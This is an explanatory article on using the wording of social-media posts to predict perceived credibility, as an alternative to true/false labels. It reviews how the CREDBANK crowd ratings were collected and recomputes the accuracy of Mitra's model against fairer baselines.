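# Credibility signals in the wording of social-media posts as an alternative to true/false labels

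## What is a credibility signal, and how does judging credibility differ from judging truth?

A credibility signal is a small observable feature of a post or its context that someone can use as evidence when deciding how far to believe the post. A post's wording supplies many such signals. Some researchers have used the wording of social-media posts about an event to estimate how accurate others will judge the event to be. They suggest that these estimates could help platforms caution readers while the facts are still unclear. Such warnings would be an alternative, or at least a supplement, to true/false labels based on fact-checkers' verdicts.

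Mitra's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Social Media Credibility* (2017), illustrates the idea with posts about two events. The first is the crash of a TransAsia airliner in Taiwan. One poster mentions "apparent footage" from dashboard cameras. Another finds it "hard to believe" that the photos are real, then adds "But maybe. Working to verify." A third calls the video "chilling". The second is a World Series baseball game in which the Kansas City Royals beat the San Francisco Giants 10-0. Posters write "Wow", "I agree!" and "SO GOOD!!!", and one says the Royals drew level in the series "in convincing fashion".

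Mitra expects most people to find the posts about the baseball game more credible than the posts about the crash, and points to their wording. The crash posts contain scepticism, hedging and anxiety, while the game posts contain enthusiasm and agreement. The comparison is loose because the events differ as much as the wording does. Anyone can look up a baseball score, but the first pictures of a crash come from strangers, and a reader might doubt them even if the posts sound confident. Both events happened, though, so truth does not explain why one set of posts seems more credible.

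### Belief, truth and the terms for each

Perceived credibility is how accurate people judge a claim or event to be, whether or not it is true. Veracity is whether the claim is true, as settled by evidence or professional fact-checkers. Mitra studied perceived credibility, using ratings from people who read posts about an event and said how accurate they thought the event was. Their answers became part of CREDBANK, a collection of Twitter posts about news events from 2014 and 2015.

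Mitra gives a philosophical reason for stopping there. Following Hilary Putnam, Mitra argues that nobody can inspect the world from outside it, so "truth" comes down to what people inside it can rationally accept. Mitra also borrows from journalism the notion of "functional truth", by which police make arrests and juries reach verdicts based on what they know at the time, and revise them later if they must. This fairly describes a rater's position, but a post rated credible can still be false. The thesis itself opens with the harm that false tweets have done, and calling those tweets false requires some standard other than what their readers believed.

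Other researchers have combined credibility and truth in the question they put to raters. In one survey for *Understanding Information Credibility on Twitter*, Sikdar, Kang and colleagues told participants that a credible message "states a true fact and/or is believable", so participants could call a message credible on either ground. They probably relied more on believability, because raters who know neither the sender nor the topic go mainly by whether the text looks believable, as Sikdar and colleagues note.

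Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the Credible Web Community Group, which formed at W3C, the web standards organisation. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) adopted the Group's definitions for their review of 175 papers, *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*. They describe a signal as a small unit of information that serves as evidence in a credibility assessment. A program first detects the signals, then combines them into a credibility score, which is a number or a grade. The program has to account for whether each signal counts for or against credibility. There is no standard scale, so a score of 0.7 from one tool cannot be compared with a 0.7 from another.

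The W3C Credible Web Community Group's *Technological Approaches to Improving Credibility Assessment on the Web* (2018) defines credibility as the degree to which information "appears nonmisleading and useful" to a given audience. Two readers can therefore understand the word correctly and still disagree about a story's credibility, while its veracity is the same for both. The Group also uses "credible" to imply that people should believe the information, at least for now. "Perceived credibility" describes how people judge information without implying that they should believe it.

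A score is invisible to readers until a platform displays a notice. A credibility label is a notice that reports doubt, lack of confirmation or a credibility grade without marking a claim as true or false, for instance "Many people discussing this report are unsure of it". A veracity label is a notice that marks a claim as true or false, usually on a fact-checker's authority. Whether credibility labels avoid ruling on truth is disputed.

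*A Structured Response to Misinformation* (Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2018) divides credibility signals into content signals and context signals. An annotator can determine content signals, such as a hedge, from the text alone, but needs outside sources or metadata for context signals, such as the author's reputation or the number of shares. Readers use both, but studies disagree about how much they rely on each. Srba and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccolo and colleagues, who compared 28 signals and found that links, publisher and author contributed most to people's judgments. They also cite a study of online health information by Chang and colleagues, in which content accounted for 57.3% of cases and source or other context for 26.0%.

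Estimating credibility from wording thus leaves out evidence that readers have been shown to use, but it can be done earlier. Mitra points out that a post's words are available from the start, whereas share counts and patterns of spread become available only after it has circulated for a while. Mitra's model reduces this advantage because it also counts words in the replies, which take time to arrive.

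### Five kinds of wording

A hedge is a word, such as "apparently" or "may", that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim. In the post about "apparent footage" of the Taiwanese crash, "apparent" is a hedge. A booster strengthens that commitment, like "undeniable" in the invented post "Undeniable: the bridge is closed."

Evidentials are words, such as "reportedly" and "discover", that show how a writer learned of a claim or their attitude towards it. During the trial of Oscar Pistorius, one poster complained about a remark made when a lawyer "told Roux to get Ubuntu book". Mitra interprets "told" as reporting the statement without committing the poster to it.

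Subjective language expresses opinion or evaluation. Researchers identify it with a published lexicon, and the one Mitra used has 8,222 words. The baseball fan who predicted that the atmosphere at the next game would be "insane" was using subjective language. Emotional tone is the feeling that a post's words convey, as in "16 disgusting and distressing abuses detailed in the CIA torture report". That post has a heated tone, but its main claim is about what a report contains, which can be checked.

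These classes overlap. "Possibly", for example, is both a hedge and an entry in the subjectivity lexicon. A program that counts words also doesn't identify what each word applies to. In one of the TransAsia posts, the poster writes that the video "may hold crucial clues", which Mitra lists as an expression of scepticism. But the poster is unsure whether the video will help investigators, not whether a plane came down.

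### Why look for an alternative to true/false labels?

Fact-checks arrive late. During the 2021 Indian state elections, people could forward claims to a WhatsApp tipline for checking, and *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) reports an average wait of 2.92 days for a published fact-check. Volunteers are faster but still take hours. In Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter), contributors write notes on posts they consider misleading, and X shows a note publicly only if other contributors rate it helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts and found a median wait of 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict on the note. It also found that 87.9% of notes never got enough votes for a verdict.

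Fact-checks and Community Notes also cover few posts. The 39 organisations in the *FACTors* (2025) dataset together published little more than 20,000 fact-checks in their busiest year. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 29,294 posts that users of X had asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to verify, and found that 3.3% of them displayed a Community Note. This low rate overstates the gap in coverage, because many of the posts were accurate and Community Notes does not display notes that confirm a post. A count of false claims alone is more informative. NewsGuard found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

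Many claims fit neither a "true" nor a "false" label. Of the 214,646 fact-checked claims in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 19.4% had ratings such as "Mixture", "Half True" or "Missing Context", more than four times the share rated true. The proportion among ordinary posts could be quite different, because fact-checkers pick claims they consider worth checking. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) gives the same caution about generalising from fact-checkers' work. In the first few hours after news breaks, there may also be no settled facts on which to base a label.

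People also disagree about who should judge. Meta replaced its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*). *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that professional and community checkers both target right-leaning misinformation more often. Critics can read this as bias, but the same pattern would appear if more of the misinformation in circulation leaned right. Professionals do not always agree among themselves. Wack and Warren cite a test by Renault and colleagues in which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed 59.3% of the time.

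### Four combinations of belief and truth

Readers may find a post credible or not, and the post may be accurate or inaccurate, which gives four combinations. Two of these are errors, which Wack and Warren call incorrect acceptance (believing something inaccurate) and incorrect rejection (doubting something accurate).

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged credible** | The death of the cricketer Phillip Hughes in November 2014 | The 2013 tweet that an explosion at the White House had injured Barack Obama |
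| **Judged not credible** | The TransAsia crash photos, for the poster who found them hard to believe | The 2014 satirical story that two Ebola victims had risen from the dead, for readers who saw the joke |

The evidence that people believed a claim varies from cell to cell. For Hughes's death, 27 of Mitra's 30 raters chose "Certainly Accurate". Nobody polled the readers of the White House tweet, but Mitra reports that the stock market lost $130 billion within seconds, which suggests that traders acted as if it were true. The Ebola story belongs in two cells because, according to Mitra, it caused widespread panic, so for some readers it was an incorrect acceptance. A claim's row in the table can change with its audience, since readers differ in what they believe, but its column depends only on whether the claim is true.

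Credibility ratings record whether people believe a report, which doesn't establish whether it is true. When posts in January 2015 reported that a kicker at Baylor had died, 18 of 30 raters judged the event probably or certainly inaccurate. Mitra's list of events gives those ratings but not what actually happened, so it can't be used to check whether the 18 were right. The cutoff for low credibility is also a choice. Posts about the 2015 Chapel Hill shooting fall into Mitra's "Low Credibility" class, although 48 of the 60 ratings were on the accurate side of the scale.

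Data from X suggest that incorrect rejection is not rare. Among the 19,042 questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true, which suggests that users question true posts about as often as false ones. Questioning a post is milder than disbelieving it, and Grok makes mistakes, but in a sample, a second AI model, Perplexity's, matched 84.2% of the "true" verdicts it could resolve. When Wack and Warren excluded queries that looked rhetorical or mocking, the share of posts rated true rose slightly, to 53.2%.

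A credibility score estimates how much people believe a claim, while a veracity label states whether the claim is true. If a platform put warnings on the posts its users doubted, it would flag the genuine photographs of the TransAsia crash but not the false White House tweet.

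## How were people's credibility judgments collected?

To learn which wording goes with belief, a program needs a record of what people believed. In *CREDBANK*, Mitra and Gilbert (2015) describe collecting such a record over 96 days, starting in October 2014. Software identified events that people were discussing on Twitter, and within a few hours of each event appearing there, paid workers judged how accurate it was.

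### From a billion tweets to a thousand events

The software started with a continuous 1% sample of the world's tweets, about 1.09 billion in all, and processed them in blocks of a million, each of which took roughly two hours to fill. It kept the English tweets and removed likely spam, such as posts from accounts less than a day old, posts entirely in capitals and posts with three or more hashtags. It also ignored each block's 50 most common words and any word that appeared fewer than ten times.

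Mitra and Gilbert then used a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation to find candidate events in each block. The model finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same tweets, without being given a list of news stories, and estimates how probable each word is within each group. They set it to find 50 groups per block and used the three most probable words from each group, such as "baylor", "kicker" and "dead", as a Twitter search that returned only tweets containing all three. The whole run produced 46,850 candidate topics.

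Most of the candidate topics were not news, so Mitra and Gilbert hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to filter them. Ten workers opened each search, read the tweets and decided whether they concerned a real occurrence at a specific time and place that would interest people beyond the poster's friends. Anyone who answered "event" also had to summarise it, which discouraged random clicking and helped identify searches too vague to describe. A topic went forward if at least six of the ten workers called it an event, and 1,049 topics (2.2%) met that threshold.

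Another 30 workers then rated each event's accuracy. They opened the same kind of search, read the tweets and chose one of five answers: "Certainly Inaccurate" (-2), "Probably Inaccurate" (-1), "Uncertain" (0), "Probably Accurate" (+1) or "Certainly Accurate" (+2). They also had to explain their choice in writing. Only people who had scored at least 75% on a qualifying test could take part, and 1,736 of them supplied the 31,470 ratings. Finally, the software collected the tweets that matched each event's three words, going back up to seven days, for a total of about 60 million tweets.

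Later work uses other totals. Mitra's thesis analyses 1,377 events and 66 million tweets, and *Automatically Identifying Fake News in Popular Twitter Threads* (Buntain and Golbeck, 2017) also gives 1,377 events as the size of CREDBANK's current version. Collection probably continued after the 2015 paper, because 96 days starting in October would end by early February, but the thesis lists events from late February.

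The third figure, 1,138, is the number left after removing repeats. A story that people discussed for hours could enter the collection several times, as Arsenal's win over Stoke City did. Mitra, Wright and Gilbert (2017), in *Credibility and the Dynamics of Collective Attention*, needed independent events for their statistics, so they looked for entries with the same three words and kept the earliest, whose raters had not already judged the same event. This method catches only exact repeats, so it would keep both entries about the shooting of Antonio Martin in December 2014, one with the words "police" and "officer" and the other with "ambulance" and "shot".

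### How far did the raters agree?

Raters mostly thought that the events were real. For 95% of events, at least half of the raters chose "Certainly Accurate", and the average rating was 1.7 out of a maximum of 2. Buntain and Golbeck report only one event that a majority rated inaccurate, the death of Baylor kicker Chris Callahan. The 18 raters who rejected the report were right, because Callahan had taken a hard hit during the game but was alive and tweeted about his supposed death afterwards.

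This lopsidedness makes it hard to assemble a "false" group to study. Buntain and Golbeck formed their "inaccurate" group from roughly the lowest-rated 15% of events, those with an average rating below 1.467. That cut-off is about midway between "Probably Accurate" and "Certainly Accurate", so raters had, on the whole, believed most of the events in the group.

Mitra and Gilbert report an intraclass correlation of 0.77 as a check on consistency. This statistic compares how much the ratings vary between events with how much they vary between raters, and it would be 1 if all the variation came from the events. The 0.77 applies to the average of 30 raters, which cancels out much of the individual disagreement. For a single rater, the standard formula gives 0.77 ÷ (30 − 29 × 0.77), or about 0.10. One worker's rating is therefore a poor guide to another's, partly because nearly all the events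 scored close to the top and there was little difference to detect.

When workers were sorting events from non-events, Mitra and Gilbert doubled the pay of those who gave the most popular answer. They designed the rating task on the same principles, so raters may also have had a financial reason to give the answer they expected from others.

Sikdar and colleagues had less success with ratings of single tweets, which they collected in two crowd surveys about Hurricane Sandy. The first survey showed the sender's picture and retweet count and also asked whether the tweet was newsworthy, while the second showed only the text. Credibility ratings from the two surveys were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.04 for tweets sent during the storm and 0.01 for tweets about the relief effort. For tweets rated newsworthy, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.76, although both surveys' figures rely on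 the same newsworthiness ratings. CREDBANK's raters had a better starting point because they read a whole stream of tweets about something other workers had already accepted as an event.

### Crowd workers and librarians

Mitra and Gilbert compared crowd workers with three reference librarians from their university, because agreement among the workers doesn't show that they judge well. In a five-day pilot, 40 workers and the three librarians rated the same 50 events. Mitra and Gilbert drew random samples of the workers' ratings, from one per event up to 40, and calculated the correlation between the samples' averages and the librarians' averages. They repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size. The correlation rose as they added workers and levelled off at about 30, which is why each event in CREDBANK has 30 raters.

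The paper does not report how high the correlation rose. The chart's axis is marked from 0.3 to 0.6, so the correlation was probably no higher than about 0.6. The pilot supports choosing 30 over 10, but a correlation can level off well below close agreement.

Mitra does report a correlation of 0.4 to 0.45 between workers' and three librarians' credibility ratings of single tweets in a separate experiment. Squaring that correlation shows that one group's ratings could account for 16% to 20% of the variation in the other's. Workers said credibility was the hardest of the experiment's four tasks, and they agreed with experts more closely when they counted people in pictures or rated the sentiment of tweets.

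In the experiment, Mitra also tested four ways of getting better answers on the credibility task. Screening workers, training them and paying a bonus for matching the majority produced the most agreement with the crowd. However, the four methods did not differ significantly in how well workers matched the librarians.

Mitra describes the annotations as "at par with" expert judgments, which is a stronger claim than these correlations support. The correlations may understate the agreement somewhat, because the average of three librarians' ratings is itself noisy. The librarians saw much the same screen as the workers, so their ratings also measure perceived credibility, unlike fact-checkers' verdicts, which assess veracity.

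### Turning 30 ratings into a class

Mitra reduces each event's ratings to one number, Pca, which is the share of raters who were certain that the event was accurate:

Pca = number of "Certainly Accurate" ratings ÷ total number of ratings

Mitra lists the number of ratings each event received at each level, from -2 to +2. An event about George Clooney at the Golden Globes has [0 0 1 1 28], so its Pca, the share of ratings that are +2, is 28/30, or 0.93. The Baylor kicker's death has [15 3 6 1 5], which gives a Pca of 5/30, or 0.17. Mitra then sorts the events into four classes.

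| Class | Pca | "Certainly Accurate" ratings out of 30 | Events | After removing repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | 0.9 to 1.0 | 27 to 30 | 421 | 342 |
| **High** | 0.8 to under 0.9 | 24 to 26 | 433 | 337 |
| **Moderate** | 0.6 to under 0.8 | 18 to 23 | 414 | 358 |
| **Low** | Under 0.6 | 0 to 17 | 109 | 101 |

To check these cut-offs, Mitra used a clustering program to group the events by the overall pattern of their ratings. The program's grouping and the cut-off grouping agreed on 77% of all pairs of events, meaning that both put the two events together or both kept them apart. Two unrelated groupings with similar class sizes would agree on about 59% of pairs, so the match is better than chance but far from exact.

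The classes are also narrow for a panel of 30. The middle of the High class is 85% "Certainly Accurate" ratings. If that share of all workers would rate an event this way, a random panel of 30 would put it in the High class only about 53% of the time. A single rating can change an event's class. Of the two entries on the Antonio Martin shooting, one received 18 "Certainly Accurate" ratings and is in the Moderate class, while the other received 17 and is in the Low class.

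Pca also doesn't depend on how the remaining raters answered. For example, one event from late 2014 was speculation on Twitter about who would be Michigan's next football coach. Its ratings were [0 1 7 15 7], so 22 of the 30 raters thought it probably or certainly accurate and only one thought it inaccurate. Its Pca is 0.23, which it would also have been if the other 23 raters had all chosen "Certainly Inaccurate" instead. It is hard to say what an accurate answer would have been, because one of the tweets was only a question about who the coach would be.

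### What does Pca measure?

The workers' written reasons indicate that they used more than the wording of the tweets. One worker trusted a report about kidnapped Nigerian schoolgirls because the tweets cited credible sources and "internet research" had confirmed it. Another rejected the Baylor rumour because they knew the player "just got hit very hard". A third was unsure about a quarrel between the basketball players Kobe Bryant and Dwight Howard because the video had no sound. Some workers chose "Certainly Inaccurate" when they couldn't find a common theme in the search results, so those ratings reflected the search results rather than the credibility of the event.

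Pca therefore combines raters' impressions of how people wrote with what the raters already knew or could look up. This makes it a reasonable measure of perceived credibility, since readers of ordinary posts can look things up too, but it also makes the effect of wording hard to isolate. If raters doubted an event because a news site had denied it, and posters hedged for the same reason, hedges would correlate with low ratings even if no rater had noticed them.

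Besides the Chapel Hill shooting, the Low class includes another real event, described in Scientific American's *Trick of Tweet*, in which police pepper-sprayed a crowd. This is expected, because an event falls into the Low class whenever fewer than 60% of raters are certain of it, and raters have good reason not to be certain about something that happened a few hours ago.

In 2015, Mitra and Gilbert overstated how much of Twitter people doubted. They found that in 23.46% of events, fewer than 70% of raters had chosen "Certainly Accurate", and wrote that this share of "the global tweet stream is not credible". But the figure is a share of events, not tweets, and it counts "Probably Accurate" ratings against an event's credibility. A later cut-off of 60% put 7.9% of events in the Low class.

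### Sampling large events instead of known rumours

Other researchers chose their events by hand. *TweetCred* (2014), a system that scores tweets for credibility, was trained on tweets from six prominent events of 2013, including the Boston Marathon bombing and Typhoon Haiyan. Crowd workers rated about 500 tweets from each event. For PHEME, which Buntain and Golbeck compare with CREDBANK, journalists from Swissinfo followed major events, picked out widely shared posts that were likely to contain or start a rumour, and judged whether each was true. Of 330 posts, they labelled 159 true, 68 false and 103 unverified.

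Mitra and Gilbert wanted every event that passed through their system to be rated, whether or not anyone had questioned it. They object to starting with cases already known to be disputed, because researchers can't use a collection of famous rumours to estimate how often people doubt the news, and its wording may be typical only of rumours that became famous.

The sample is broad, but only among large English-language events, because the system had to detect an event to include it. A word had to appear at least ten times in a block to count. Each block was a 1% sample of two hours of tweets, so ten appearances correspond to about 1,000 tweets across Twitter. A rumour that only a few hundred people shared would not have qualified.

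A broad collection also gives researchers few falsehoods to study, because most events that thousands of people discuss really happened. CREDBANK has four times as many entries as PHEME but only one event that most raters believed to be inaccurate, compared with 68 posts in PHEME that journalists judged false.

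## How well does wording predict the credibility of an event?

Researchers were predicting credibility ratings before CREDBANK existed. For *Information Credibility on Twitter*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2011) had crowd workers judge 747 news topics and set aside 139 ambiguous ones. That left 306 topics rated "almost certainly true" and 302 judged probably or certainly false. They trained a program to tell the two groups apart using features of the text, the users and the way the posts spread. It classified 86% of the topics correctly, where guessing would get about half. In the abstract, they report a lower range, 70% to 80%, for precision (the share of a program's positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that it finds). That range matches their results from using one kind of feature at a time. Buntain and Golbeck report lower accuracy for a 2013 follow-up,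 giving 64% in one place and 61.81% in another.

Text was only one part of that program. To find out how much wording could predict, Mitra, Graham Wright and Eric Gilbert developed a model, published in 2017, that predicts an event's credibility class mainly from the language of the posts about it.

### Counting words in 1,377 events

The model uses 15 linguistic measures. Eleven are word lists for subjective language, positive emotion, negative emotion, anxiety, hedges, boosters, evidentials, modal words such as "should", negations such as "neither", exclusion words such as "except", and conjunctions. The other four cover hashtags, question marks, quotations, and capitalised terms.

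Each entry on a word list is a separate feature, so the model can treat two hedges differently. The lists have 9,659 entries in total, and the four other measures bring the number of features to 9,663. Subjective language accounts for 85% of the features.

Mitra counted the features separately in each event's original tweets and in the replies, because people may use the same word differently when they react to a post. The reply counts leave out subjective language, which Mitra considered more meaningful in original posts. Together, the two sets contain about 11,100 counts for each event, or eight times the number of events.

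There are also nine controls: the number of posts, their average length and their total number of words, each measured separately for original tweets, retweets and replies. The controls matter because events differ widely in size. CREDBANK has 204,026 tweets for one story about the footballer Steven Gerrard and 544 for a Chelsea match, so almost any common word will appear more often in the Gerrard story. Mitra tried several ways of adjusting the word counts for event size, found no significant improvement and kept the raw counts.

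### Ordered logistic regression and the lasso

Mitra's four classes (Low, Moderate, High and Perfect) have an order, but there is no fixed distance between them. Ordered logistic regression is designed for this kind of outcome. It multiplies each count, x, by a weight, β, and adds up the results to give the event a single score:

s = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

A positive weight pushes the event towards the Perfect class and a negative weight pushes it towards Low. Three cut-points, θ, separate the four classes, and the probability that an event belongs above a given cut-point is:

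P(above cut-point k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s − θₖ))

Suppose an event scores 1 and the cut-points are −2, 0 and 1.5 (all invented numbers). The formula gives a 95% chance that the event is above Low, a 73% chance that it is above Moderate and a 38% chance that it is above High. Starting from 100% and subtracting each figure from the one before gives 5% for Low, 22% for Moderate and 35% for High. The remaining 38% is for Perfect, so the model would predict Perfect. The R package Mitra used, glmnetcr, fits a close variant of this formula.

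With 11,100 counts and only 1,377 events, ordinary regression could find weights that reproduce the ratings perfectly and still be useless for a new event. Mitra therefore added a lasso penalty, which makes large weights costly. The software looks for the weights that minimise:

deviance + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + |β₃| + …)

Deviance measures how badly the model fits, and is lower when the model gives a higher probability to each event's actual class. The number λ sets how heavily the model is penalized for its weights. A word gets a weight of exactly zero if it doesn't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty.

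When several words tend to appear together, as "no doubt" and "undoubtedly" might, the lasso usually keeps one and gives the others a weight of zero. A word with zero weight may therefore still be related to credibility.

### How closely does the model fit?

A model with no features has a deviance of 3,937. The nine controls reduce this to 3,500, so they explain 11% of the deviance. Adding the wording of the original tweets raises the figure to 64.5%, and adding the wording of the replies instead raises it to 59.3%. The full model, which uses both, explains 70.0%. Original tweets and replies evidently carry much of the same information, since adding the replies to the original tweets gains only 5.5 points.

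Mitra also fitted a separate model for each kind of wording. Each model includes the controls, so the figures below all start from 11%.

| Kind of wording | Entries on the list | Deviance explained | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subjective language** | 8,222 | 60.9% | 1,063 |
| **Positive emotion** | 499 | 40.8% | 621 |
| **Negative emotion** | 408 | 40.0% | 665 |
| **Anxiety** | 91 | 21.0% | 191 |
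| **Boosters** | 145 | 19.8% | 160 |
| **Hedges** | 125 | 18.2% | 143 |
| **Evidentials** | 82 | 16.6% | 96 |
| **Conjunctions** | 28 | 14.1% | 48 |
| **Exclusion words** | 17 | 12.5% | 28 |
| **Negations** | 12 | 12.3% | 47 |
| **Modal words** | 30 | 12.2% | 24 |

Subjective language predicts credibility best, followed by positive and negative emotion. Hedges explain about 18%, only seven points more than the controls alone, which is perhaps surprising because they express doubt most directly.

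The ranking largely follows the length of the lists, however. A model with more degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of weights it can adjust) can fit the data more closely whether or not the words are informative. Dividing each category's gain over the controls by its extra degrees of freedom gives 0.047 percentage points for subjective language, 0.049 for positive emotion and 0.054 for hedges. By that measure, hedges do slightly better than subjective language, but the list of them is far shorter.

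A few of the published figures also look wrong. Mitra reports that a "mixed" category, made up of the 111 phrases that appear on more than one list, explains 39% of the deviance with 633 degrees of freedom. But 111 phrases, counted once in tweets and once in replies, can have at most 222 weights. The 47 degrees of freedom for negations also exceed what 12 words and the controls could provide.

The 70% for the full model is a poor guide to how well it would predict the credibility of new events. The model has 1,234 degrees of freedom for 1,377 events, and Mitra calculated the fit on the same events used to set the weights. A model with so many degrees of freedom can learn the peculiarities of individual stories. For example, if an unusual word happened to appear mostly in posts about one doubtful event, a negative weight on that word would improve the fit without helping to predict the credibility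 of other events.

Mitra reports that the improvement in fit is statistically significant, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. But the standard test assumes that the features were fixed in advance, whereas the lasso selected them from thousands of candidates because they fitted these events. The model's accuracy on events that weren't used to fit it is more informative.

### Exact matches and partial credit

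Mitra trained the model on three quarters of the events and tested it on the rest, using a form of cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out events). The model predicted the exact class 42.59% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four classes at random.

No model could score close to 100% on this test, because the classes are so narrow that a new panel of raters would often put the same event in a different class. Some of the model's apparent errors are therefore errors in the raters' labels.

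Mitra also argues that some errors are worse than others, such as predicting Low rather than High for an event in the Perfect class. The most generous scoring scheme gives full credit for an exact match, half credit for a miss by one class and a quarter for a miss by two. The model scores 67.78% under this scheme.

*Finding Credibility Clues on Twitter*, a press release from Mitra's university, Georgia Tech, reports that the model "matched the humans' opinions about 68 percent of the time", compared with a random baseline of 25%. The thesis makes the same comparison. But the 68% includes partial credit, while the 25% counts only exact matches. Random guesses are also often one or two classes off, and they should get the same partial credit.

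The baselines can be scored again using the number of events in each class. Always guessing High, for instance, would be exactly right for 433 events, one class off for 835 and two classes off for 109:

(433 + 0.5 × 835 + 0.25 × 109) ÷ 1,377 = 63.7%

The table gives results for three trivial methods. The partial-credit baselines are calculated here from Mitra's published figures and do not appear in the thesis. The last two columns use a different set of class shares, also from the thesis.

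| Method | Exact matches | With partial credit | Exact matches, other shares | With partial credit, other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guessing evenly among the classes** | 25.0% | 51.4% | 25.0% | 52.8% |
| **Always guessing Moderate** | 30.1% | 57.4% | 40.7% | 64.8% |
| **Always guessing High** | 31.4% | 63.7% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| **Mitra's model** | 42.6% | 67.8% | 42.6% | 67.8% |

On either set of shares, the model's lead under partial credit shrinks from 43 points to three or four. A method that ignores the tweets and assigns every event to the same middle class gets nearly as much credit.

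The choice of class shares for the comparison matters more for exact matches. In Mitra's list of classes, High is the most common, with 31.4% of events, and the model is 11 points more accurate than always guessing High. But the table of accuracy results implies that the test events were 5.3% Low, 40.7% Moderate, 31.7% High and 22.3% Perfect. If so, always guessing Moderate would be right 40.7% of the time, and the model would be only two points better. The two sets of shares should agree, since Mitra kept the class proportions the same in training and testing.

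The list of classes is probably right. Multiplying the model's recall for each class by the class sizes on the list gives an overall accuracy of 42.7%, almost exactly what Mitra reports, while using the shares in the baseline columns gives 44.9%. Those shares also match how often the model predicted each class, so they probably describe its predictions and were put in the baseline columns by mistake.

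The fairest comparison is therefore 43% against 31%. Scientific American made nearly the same comparison, with 43% against 32% for always guessing High. It also reported a score of 65% under a simpler scheme that gives half credit for a miss by one class and none for larger misses. It did not report the matching baseline, which is about 62% for always guessing High.

An 11-point lead suggests that the model learned something about perceived credibility, but the exact size of the lead is uncertain. The test set is a quarter of the events, about 344, so chance alone could move the result by five points in either direction. Mitra also reports accuracy only for the full model, so it isn't clear how much of the lead comes from words and how much from the controls.

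The third reason is that the language model used all 1,377 entries in CREDBANK, including the 239 repeats that Mitra and colleagues left out of their study of collective attention. The thesis's sample of events lists the arrest of George Zimmerman twice, with the same 45,645 tweets and ratings. If copies of a story were in both the training and test sets, the model could have predicted the rating by recognising the story rather than from its wording.

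All of the events also come from the same few months. Mitra didn't test the model on a later period, when people would have been discussing different stories.

### Can the model find the events people doubt?

The model does worst on the Low class, which would matter most to a platform that wanted to caution readers. Fewer than one in five of the events it classifies as Low belong to that class (17.9% precision), and it misses almost nine in ten of the events that do (11.8% recall).

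Mitra doesn't publish a full breakdown of right and wrong predictions, but it can be reconstructed by comparing results under the different scoring schemes. For example, recall for Low rises by 34.6 points, from 11.8% to 46.4%, when a miss by one class earns half credit, so the model must have classified twice that share, 69.2% of Low events, as Moderate. The rest of the table is worked out the same way and scaled up to all 1,377 events. Rounding could shift these numbers by a few events.

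| Class from the raters | Model predicts Low | Model predicts Moderate | Model predicts High | Model predicts Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** (109 events) | 13 | 75 | 20 | 1 |
| **Moderate** (414) | 33 | 232 | 112 | 37 |
| **High** (433) | 17 | 155 | 167 | 94 |
| **Perfect** (421) | 9 | 98 | 138 | 176 |

If a platform put a warning on every event the model classified as Low, it would issue 72 warnings. Thirteen would be on events that were actually Low, and nine would be on events that at least nine in ten raters were certain about. A random choice of 72 events would include about six Low events, so the model does better than chance, but 96 of the 109 Low events would still have no warning.

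The platform could also warn about events that the model classified as Moderate. It would then catch 88 of the 109 Low events, but it would flag 632 events, or 46% of the collection, and readers would soon learn to ignore such frequent warnings. Of the flagged events, 279 would be in the High or Perfect class.

Partial credit hides this problem. The model gets half a point for rating a Low event Moderate, but a platform that warned only about events rated Low would not warn readers about that event.

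Mitra's thesis describes the model as "an empirical result, not a deployable system" and says it could not verify facts or debunk rumours on its own. Mitra suggests combining wording with other signals, such as the author, the type of source and the timing of the posts. Georgia Tech's press release also says the system is not yet deployable, but describes a possible app that would display an event's perceived trustworthiness as the story unfolds.

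### Do other signals work better?

Castillo and colleagues compared several kinds of signal by training a separate program on each. Text features alone gave an accuracy of 74%, user features gave 73%, and features of how posts spread gave 76%. The best result, 79%, came from four features that measured how heavily a topic's tweets concentrated on a single link, hashtag, user mention or author. They concluded that text and author features are "not enough by themselves".

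The differences may be too small to support a ranking. Every rate in the comparison is a multiple of 1/33, which suggests it used only 33 topics from each group. If so, the gap between 74% and 79% amounts to three topics. The "text" category also included links, hashtags and user mentions, so it wasn't a test of wording alone.

CREDBANK offers a larger test of a signal that has nothing to do with words. Mitra and colleagues examined whether public attention to an event came in repeated bursts. They took CREDBANK's 1,138 distinct events and divided each one's history into ten-minute windows. A window counted as a minor peak if it had more tweets than any of the three windows before it or the three after it. They then calculated:

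minor peak attention = tweets in minor peaks ÷ all tweets about the event

This share is high when people keep coming back to a story. It doesn't depend on the total number of tweets, so a small event can score as high as a large one. Mitra and colleagues repeated the calculation using the number of different people posting, in case automated accounts had created some of the bursts.

Events with more of this renewed attention had lower credibility ratings. The correlation with Pca was −0.33 for both tweets and people, and the difference was statistically significant between every pair of credibility classes. The height of an event's largest peak was much less useful.

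The Chapel Hill shooting, in which three Muslim students were killed, ended up in the Low credibility class. People on Twitter argued for days about whether the motive was hatred or, as the authorities first suggested, a parking dispute, and attention to the event surged several times. The raters were probably more unsure about the motive than about the deaths.

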